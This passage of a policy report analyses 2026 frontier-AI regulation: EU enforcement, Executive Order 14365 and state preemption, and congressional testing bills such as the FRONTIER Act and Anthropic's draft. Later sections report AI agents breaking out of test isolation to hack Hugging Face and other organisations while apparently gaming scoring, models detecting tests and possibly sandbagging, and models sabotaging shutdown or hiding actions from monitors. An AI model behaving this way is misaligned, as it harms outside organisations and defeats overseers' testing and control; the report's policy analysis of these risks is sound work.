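For the first year, developers had these duties but the Commission couldn't fine them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and examine a model, directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. A recall would stop a hosted service but do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

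The Commission can also fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice reviews these fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. The duties don't depend on who leads the Commission, because only the EU's legislators can repeal them.

The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, so even an investigation that began on the first day could take many months. Models that were already on the European market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. American developers may also face conflicting demands if the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 limits what they can show foreign governments. A developer that dislikes the European rules can keep a model out of Europe, but it would lose access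 to a very large market. If it does sell there, Americans may also benefit from the tests, because they will usually use the same model.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump wants to replace state AI laws with a single federal rule, and on 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order had the Justice Department create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

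Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties precedence over state law. An executive order is none of these, so it needs authority from one of them to displace state law, just as Truman's seizure of the steel mills needed such authority. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, was plainly right on this narrow point when he wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

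In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A rejected proposal is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than a statute, but Justice Black counted a rejected amendment against Truman. An order that tried to suspend SB 53 outright could therefore fall into Jackson's third category, where presidential power is weakest. Executive Order 14365 avoids that problem by telling officials to sue, withhold money and issue statements, but each of these actions needs its own legal basis.

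### The case for one national rule

The administration gave its reasons on 20 March 2026 in a legislative framework, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones". It argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security, and that they shouldn't punish developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning rules, and control over their own use of AI.

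The best part of this argument is that a developer can't sensibly train a separate model for Illinois, so Illinois's rules on model development effectively also govern the models used by Texans, who never voted for the Illinois legislature. The number of proposals is also daunting. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures.

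Most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier safety, and the enacted frontier laws conflict little. A developer can write one plan for all three states, report incidents within 72 hours and hire one auditor. All three laws also let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials designate one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the US and abroad, on published safety plans. The patchwork argument applies much more to possible future laws than to these.

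EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. The framework also includes a request for Congress to preempt state law, which would hardly be needed if the executive could do so alone. The leading House bill would partly preempt state law, and its sponsors were still rewriting that clause in November.

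### Suing the states

Without a federal statute that preempts a state law, the Justice Department needs a constitutional objection to challenge it. It could argue, for example, that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs even though nearly all the farms were in other states. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, so it would probably survive the same challenge.

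The administration could also rely on foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with foreign governments. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), it held that a president's memorandum couldn't make Texas courts obey an international ruling that Congress had not turned into law. Posting a safety plan on a website interferes with diplomacy less than the insurance law did.

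The First Amendment is a more serious threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions about controversial risks. California would answer that the law asks for facts about how a company manages a dangerous product. If the developer won, California could lose the power to require the published plan, which most of SB 53's other requirements depend on.

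Suits by xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's 2024 AI Act could have tested some of these theories, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled. The act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the original act amid complaints from businesses.

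### The FTC's statement and the broadband money

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the FTC argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The theory, which Executive Order 14365 had suggested, is that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is forcing the developer to deceive its customers, which the FTC Act prohibits. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law".

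EPIC's reply is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law if Congress authorized the agency to issue it, but a policy statement is not such a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a drug company relied on an FDA declaration that federal labelling rules preempted lawsuits in state courts. The Supreme Court gave the declaration no weight, partly because the FDA had not let states comment on it first. The FTC has at least asked for comments, but a judge would still decide independently whether the FTC Act conflicts with a particular state law. The theory also barely applies to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because none of them requires a developer to change a model's answers.

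The funding condition could put more pressure on states. Congress created the $42 billion broadband program in 2021, and the condition applies to money left over once a state has paid for its internet connections. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants if it states them clearly, but the president can't add new ones on his own. A federal appeals court held in *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018) that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorisation from Congress. The administration would have to argue that the broadband statute gives officials enough discretion over leftover money to consider a state's AI laws, which is a strained reading of a law about internet access. A state could probably win that case, but a governor who needs the money this year may prefer to weaken the AI law.

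## Bills in Congress that would require testing

A statute could settle most of the questions that executive orders leave open, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a testing law for frontier models. Members of both parties had introduced bills, and several other proposals existed only as outlines or private drafts. Most of these bills and proposals would have someone other than the developer examine the most powerful models. They differ much more over what would happen if a model did poorly.

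| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced July 2026 | Introduced September 2025 | Introduced 2026 | Private draft |
| Outside examiner | Private verifier with a federal licence | Energy Department | National Security Agency | Private evaluator on a federal register |
| Standard | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No pass mark | No pass mark | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
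| Who can block a model | Commerce secretary | Nobody, once the developer has taken part | Nobody | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| How a developer appeals | Hearing at the department, then a federal court | No special procedure | No order to appeal | Argues its case to the judge before any order |

### Three sizes of developer in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed of these proposals. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety part as a separate bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three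 Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

The text, published as the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A company's duties then depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
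- A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must also publish a safety plan, follow it, register with the department and pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year.
- A "very large" developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

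A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had spent $20 billion on training but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however dangerous its model was. The department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to close this gap.

The FRONTIER Act's safety plan would be stricter than the one required by California's SB 53, which lets each developer decide what to promise. The act would require a new under secretary of commerce for AI security to set minimum requirements within 180 days. Every plan would have to cover how the developer assesses each model for catastrophic capabilities and how it uses the results to decide on release. In practice, large developers would have to test their models, although the rigour of the tests would depend on regulations that do not exist yet.

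The bill would also fix a weakness in how the states define incidents by requiring developers to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This would probably cover some of the break-ins by models in 2026, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A violation could cost up to $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could cost about $30 million.

### What the licensed verifiers would do

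The bill calls the verifiers independent verification organizations. To get a licence, a private body must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would be the main pressure on them to do good work.

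An Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own plan, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would also have to judge whether the plan was good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is sensible in principle but very hard to apply. No one can reliably estimate the chance that a particular model will help someone start a pandemic, and a developer can always predict enormous benefits for medicine. The developer also chooses its verifier, and two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

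The verifier must report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't suppress a bad report. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is enough. The reports cover models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it sells. The department can order an extra assessment whenever it needs one, for example after an incident. But the bill doesn't require a verifier to examine each new model before release, so a developer could launch one between reports.

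The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to make the fixes. The department's regulations might, but if they don't, a developer could answer every report on time and still leave the problems unfixed, even if its verifier found the answers inadequate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model of private verification, welcomed the bill but asked for government tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

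### Emergency orders

The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of every size. A narrower order could, for example, cut off one group of users or require a particular safeguard.

The procedure has several steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the secretary can act first and explain in writing.
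2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing at the department. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before it does, the secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the D.C. Circuit. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

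A developer that disobeyed would risk a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill gives developers much better protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its models without publishing a reason. The secretary would have to write down the facts behind a final order, state the conditions for lifting it and notify Congress within three days. Courts could also review the order for arbitrariness, which the Export Control Reform Act does not allow. Protection is weaker for provisional orders, because no court could review one until a final order had replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order without a judge ever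 looking at the evidence.

The bill also defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. Read literally, the definition requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster itself. A developer would argue that Congress meant something stricter.

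The emergency procedure would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department had based its June directive on such a risk, the directive would have been unenforceable. Officials could still try to get around this restriction by citing a smaller danger. It would not affect the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, which rested on other grounds.

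### State law and Trahan's rewrite

The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether this covers laws already in force, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their control over how people use AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law.

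The clause has no end date. A broader clause in the June draft, on how developers build models, would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, but it still met strong opposition. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, wrote to Congress asking it to remove preemption from the plan, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

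In November Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the duty to report incidents. Developers whose AI systems help to create their own successors with little human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement, would face extra disclosure and audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The July text is still the only one introduced, so the new clauses are known only from press accounts.

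### Bills that put government testers in charge

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories and has long experience handling dangerous secrets. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models above a computing threshold would have to submit them for testing before putting them on the market. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the fine for noncompliance as at least $1 million a day and reports that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025.

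The US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would make a model's release depend on taking part in the testing programme, not on getting a good result. Officials who disliked a model might still delay it by saying that their tests weren't finished. The bill's stated purposes are to give Congress data and lessons for later regulation. Within 360 days the Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI, a research institute that thinks superintelligent AI could destroy civilisation, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* because even nationalisation is among the options.

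Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) comes closest to making Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the bill would not require government approval or any fix to the model. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) adds that developers would have to register their models and hand over the weights. The minimum fine for refusing would be $100,000 a day while the model remains available. That amount is trivial for a large developer, so a court would have to impose a much larger fine to deter one.

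Another Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45-day access to models. Its supporters tried to pass it on 29 September by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and a Republican objected. The failure therefore gives little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep pushing it.

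### Kill switches and a duty of care

Some members of Congress would rather ensure that developers can switch their models off. Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the bill in mid-September. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

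The House has a more careful version, the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that it would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The Homeland Security secretary could order the developer to limit, suspend or shut down a model after certain events, such as the model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. The death and damage thresholds are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the bill deals with models after such events and would not require anyone to check for dangerous behavior before release.

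The most powerful senators involved, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were instead negotiating over a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

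### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately among members of Congress. The bill builds on a framework the company published in June, which would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The framework would therefore cover start-ups that have large research budgets but no sales, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly.

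The draft sets much stricter conditions for blocking a model. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must threaten over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, reports that even then the department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other federal agency could halt one independently.

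Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since two departments had acted against the company within four months, but that does not make the design wrong. Requiring a judge to hear both sides before a model goes offline would prevent most political abuse, and courts can act within hours when necessary. But the government would bear the burden of proof in a technical dispute where the developer knows far more than anyone else.

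The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which is the point in dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

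### The SAFE AI Act outline and the far end of the range

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require safety plans and incident reports, have outsiders check developers' work, and impose civil penalties. The government would have emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors were still taking advice on the bill's text.

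They differ from the July FRONTIER Act mainly in how they treat state rules. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so California or Illinois could keep stricter rules. Maloy, from Utah, also wants states to be able to set their own safeguards, so views on preemption in Congress do not split strictly along party lines.

A few members would go much further. Representative Pramila Jayapal has a plan to charter AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that Sanders proposed a 20-year prison term for developing it. Such a ban would make testing before release largely irrelevant, because building the system would already be a crime.

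### One dangerous model under three designs

Suppose a very large developer plans to launch a new model on 15 March. On 1 March an outside expert finds that anyone with a little patience can get past the model's safeguards and have it plan an attack that could shut down a regional power grid for weeks. The developer thinks the expert is exaggerating and still intends to launch on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the expert would be the company's licensed verifier. If the verifier judged the risk imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce secretary by 4 March. If the secretary served a provisional order on 6 March, the order would stop the launch. The developer could ask for a hearing until 16 March and get a decision by 15 April. It could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, which could keep the model off the market until 14 July and be renewed after that.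 If the developer repaired the safeguard and met the order's conditions, the secretary would have to lift the order.

Under Anthropic's draft, a registered evaluator would also have until 4 March to report. The Commerce Department would then take its evidence to a judge. If it filed on 5 March and the judge took nine days, as a judge of the same court did over the TikTok ban, the ruling would come on 14 March, the day before launch. If the judge took longer, the department could not stop the release on its own. The judge might also let the launch proceed after finding that a grid attack was possible but not imminent, because no particular attacker was known to be preparing one.

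Under Warner's bill, the National Security Agency would have had the model since 22 February and might well have found the weakness before the expert did. The agency could warn the developer, and most developers would probably listen. If this developer did not, it could legally launch on 15 March, because the agency would have had the model for the required 21 days. Officials who still wanted to stop the launch would have to rely on existing powers such as export controls, which are of doubtful use against a hosted model.

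The FRONTIER Act protects the public best if the expert is right, but it also harms the developer most if the expert is wrong. Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome depends heavily on how quickly a judge acts and how the judge interprets one word. Warner's bill would ensure that the government knew about the danger, which current law does not guarantee, but it would not ensure that anyone could prevent it.

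### Prospects in the next Congress

All of the introduced bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Trahan's rewrite makes that timetable look very optimistic. In November members could also still add provisions to the annual defence bill, but the AI provisions they were fighting to add concerned chip exports to China.

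The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They also have reason to act. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In June, Axios predicted that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own AI framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal, and her willingness to proceed without Obernolte fits that prediction.

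Passing a bill would be harder in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the rule that lets a minority extend debate indefinitely. A united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Hawley and Kennedy are plausible candidates because they have written AI safety bills. Others may ask for preemption of state law in return, as Cruz and Thune did in their talks, but House Democrats have been moving away from preemption. A bill that overrides state law might gain Republican senators and lose House Democrats, though a House majority that large could still pass it without some of them.

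President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote in favour, even if every Democrat did. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development, and in March his administration asked for a light national standard that would displace state rules on developing AI. A strict law that let states go further would be nearly the opposite. But he also acknowledged, in an Accord he signed, that it may make sense to write its steps into law over time, and a bill built around outside audits would give him an easy way to claim credit.

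Democrats also have to decide who writes the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and Democrat George Whitesides, already has more than two dozen House members and plans to help write legislation. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees in July, so even a popular testing bill could spend months in the House before it reached the Senate.

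## Arguments for and against mandatory testing

President Trump says the government's existing powers over AI companies are strong enough, which would make a testing law unnecessary. On 14 September 2026 he posted that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As an example, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

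The argument that the government already has regulatory power over AI models has some merit. In June the Commerce Department took two of the world's best models off the market with one unpublished directive. But it acted three days after their public release, once officials had heard about a weakness that someone else had found. No federal law requires developers to show new models to the government, and a president can't act on a danger he doesn't know about. The government's criminal power is weaker than it sounds, because federal hacking law mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally. If a company's AI agents break into a stranger's network without anyone at the company intending it, prosecutors may have no one to charge.

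### Competition and caution

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, gave a different reason not to change the law. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, he told them to slow down and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that a worried developer can stop on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Competition discourages developers from delaying a release to test. If two developers have similar models ready and one spends an extra month testing, it loses a month of customers to the other, whose model is no safer. Both might prefer that both test for a month, but neither can bring that about alone, and an agreement between them could violate antitrust law. A statute would make both wait. Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge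 to pause because of competition.

This is probably the best argument for mandatory testing, though it applies only to companies the law covers. Legislators should also be a little suspicious of it, since a large developer that asks for rules may want them partly to slow down its competitors. Vice President JD Vance said on 14 September that he was uneasy about who was asking for the rules, according to the opinion newsletter amuse on X.

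Voluntary schemes also do not cover anyone who refuses to join. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The gap in coverage is small for now among the best-known American developers, because five of them have agreements with CAISI. The companies without agreements are mostly start-ups and foreign developers, and a statute would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that gives its weights away. The stronger reason for a law is that the five can leave their agreements. A developer is most likely to withdraw when it expects a model to do badly in testing, so a voluntary scheme may lose members when their models most need to be tested.

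### What outsiders can find out

ARI and its allies also complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the newest models can do. The summer's incidents support that complaint. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them months earlier.

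So the companies knew more than the public, but OpenAI didn't know enough either. That weakens the usual reply to this argument, that Congress could simply make developers disclose what they know. Disclosure laws cost less than testing and the states already have them, but a developer can disclose only what it has noticed, and an outside tester may notice something the developer missed.

Testing alone doesn't inform the public, however. CAISI still tests models but no longer publishes its reports. If a mandatory scheme worked the same way, only the company and a few officials would know the results. To inform the public, the law would have to require publication, at least of a summary that leaves out anything useful to attackers.

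### Rules that a developer can read

A developer that wants to comply with government policy today has no rule to follow. Dean Ball made this complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. He argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. Ball is not enthusiastic about regulation, and he helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan. He also has an interest in predictable rules, because he left the foundation to build a policy team at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

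A statute could require the standard to be published, set a deadline for the decision and let the developer appeal to a judge. It would also last beyond one administration, which matters given CAISI's recent history. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the White House pushed out Collin Burns, one of the center's short-lived directors, over his ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department also removed a web page about the center's testing agreements without explanation. The executive branch could do all this without a change in the law because Congress has never written the center's duties into statute.

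If a statute sets a vague standard, developers can face penalties while its meaning remains uncertain for years. A durable law is also hard to correct. If Congress had written a testing law in 2023, it would probably have defined dangerous models by the computing power used in training, and people would now be arguing about how to change that definition. Congress can limit this problem by setting the duty and the right of appeal in the statute and letting an agency update the tests.

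Ball proposes regulating developers rather than individual models. According to a summary by SmarterX, an AI education company, certified independent auditors would check each lab against its own published safety framework. This would spare developers a dispute over every release. But, as with the Illinois audit, a company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

### What a test can miss

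Opponents of mandatory testing have a good technical argument, shared by many safety researchers, that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability, such as attacking a network, but can't prove that it has none. A frontier model can do an enormous number of things, and testers try only a few thousand of them. When they find nothing dangerous, the model may be harmless, or they may have used the wrong prompts or tools or spent too little time. *amuse on X* cites a guide from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, to argue that audits depend on what a model is used for, and adds that no single audit uncovers every problem.

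A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a safety test that it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or do worse than it can on a task where doing well would get it restricted. In a simpler case, Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

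The Associated Press compares AI testing unfavourably with federal crash tests, in which researchers drive a car into a wall, measure the damage to a dummy and publish the results. The comparison understates one difficulty of AI testing, since a model, unlike a car, can behave differently because it is being tested.

Testers can partly make up for the weakness of current tests by hiding the signs of a test, examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, or training a copy on the dangerous task to see whether an ability appears that the model had not shown. All of these methods need deep access to the model, which a developer may refuse unless the law requires it. The weakness of current tests is therefore partly a reason to give testers more power, as well as a reason not to let anybody treat a pass as proof of safety.

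One argument against mandatory testing is that it may give false assurance. A hospital that hears a model "passed government testing" may drop its own precautions, and the developer may advertise the pass. A law can reduce this danger by requiring testers to report what they tried and what they couldn't rule out, and by keeping developers liable for harm even if their models pass. Some danger would remain, because most customers will read only that the model passed.

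A test before public release also comes too late for some risks. Developers first use new models internally for weeks or months, often to write code and run experiments, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not a product that customers had bought. In its letter, ARI therefore asks for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally". This is sensible, but a developer makes many internal versions of a model, and no agency could test them all. Congress would have to choose which event triggers a test, such as the first time a developer gives a new model broad access to its own systems.

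Opponents can also point out that several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests. METR examined the July attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The opponents' argument is that if testing can set off an attack, a law requiring more testing will lead to more attacks.

The developers ran those tests themselves, with no rule on how to isolate a dangerous model, and a law could set one. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to meet containment standards, and a leak from one would not justify putting the pathogen into general use untested. But the argument does hold against a statute that requires aggressive hacking tests without requiring containment, because such a statute could make things worse.

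### Whether the government could run the tests

CAISI is very small for the job. Even if half of a $10 million federal technology loan counts towards its funding for the year, as Transformer counts it, the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The difference may already show in the results. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. (CAISI may have passed its findings on privately.)

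Testing requires expert staff and computing power as well as money. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing he wants experts to come for "tours of duty", which he said would take more resources. Testers can run a model on its developer's machines, but the developer may then be able to see the test questions, so classified tests need secure government computers.

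*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's regular budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the true need is closer to $100 million, and he offered, then withdrew, an amendment for that amount. If there were 20 major releases a year, $100 million would come to $5 million per release, which is very little for companies that spend billions on training. Congress could charge these companies fees to cover the cost, as it has charged drug companies for FDA reviews since 1992.

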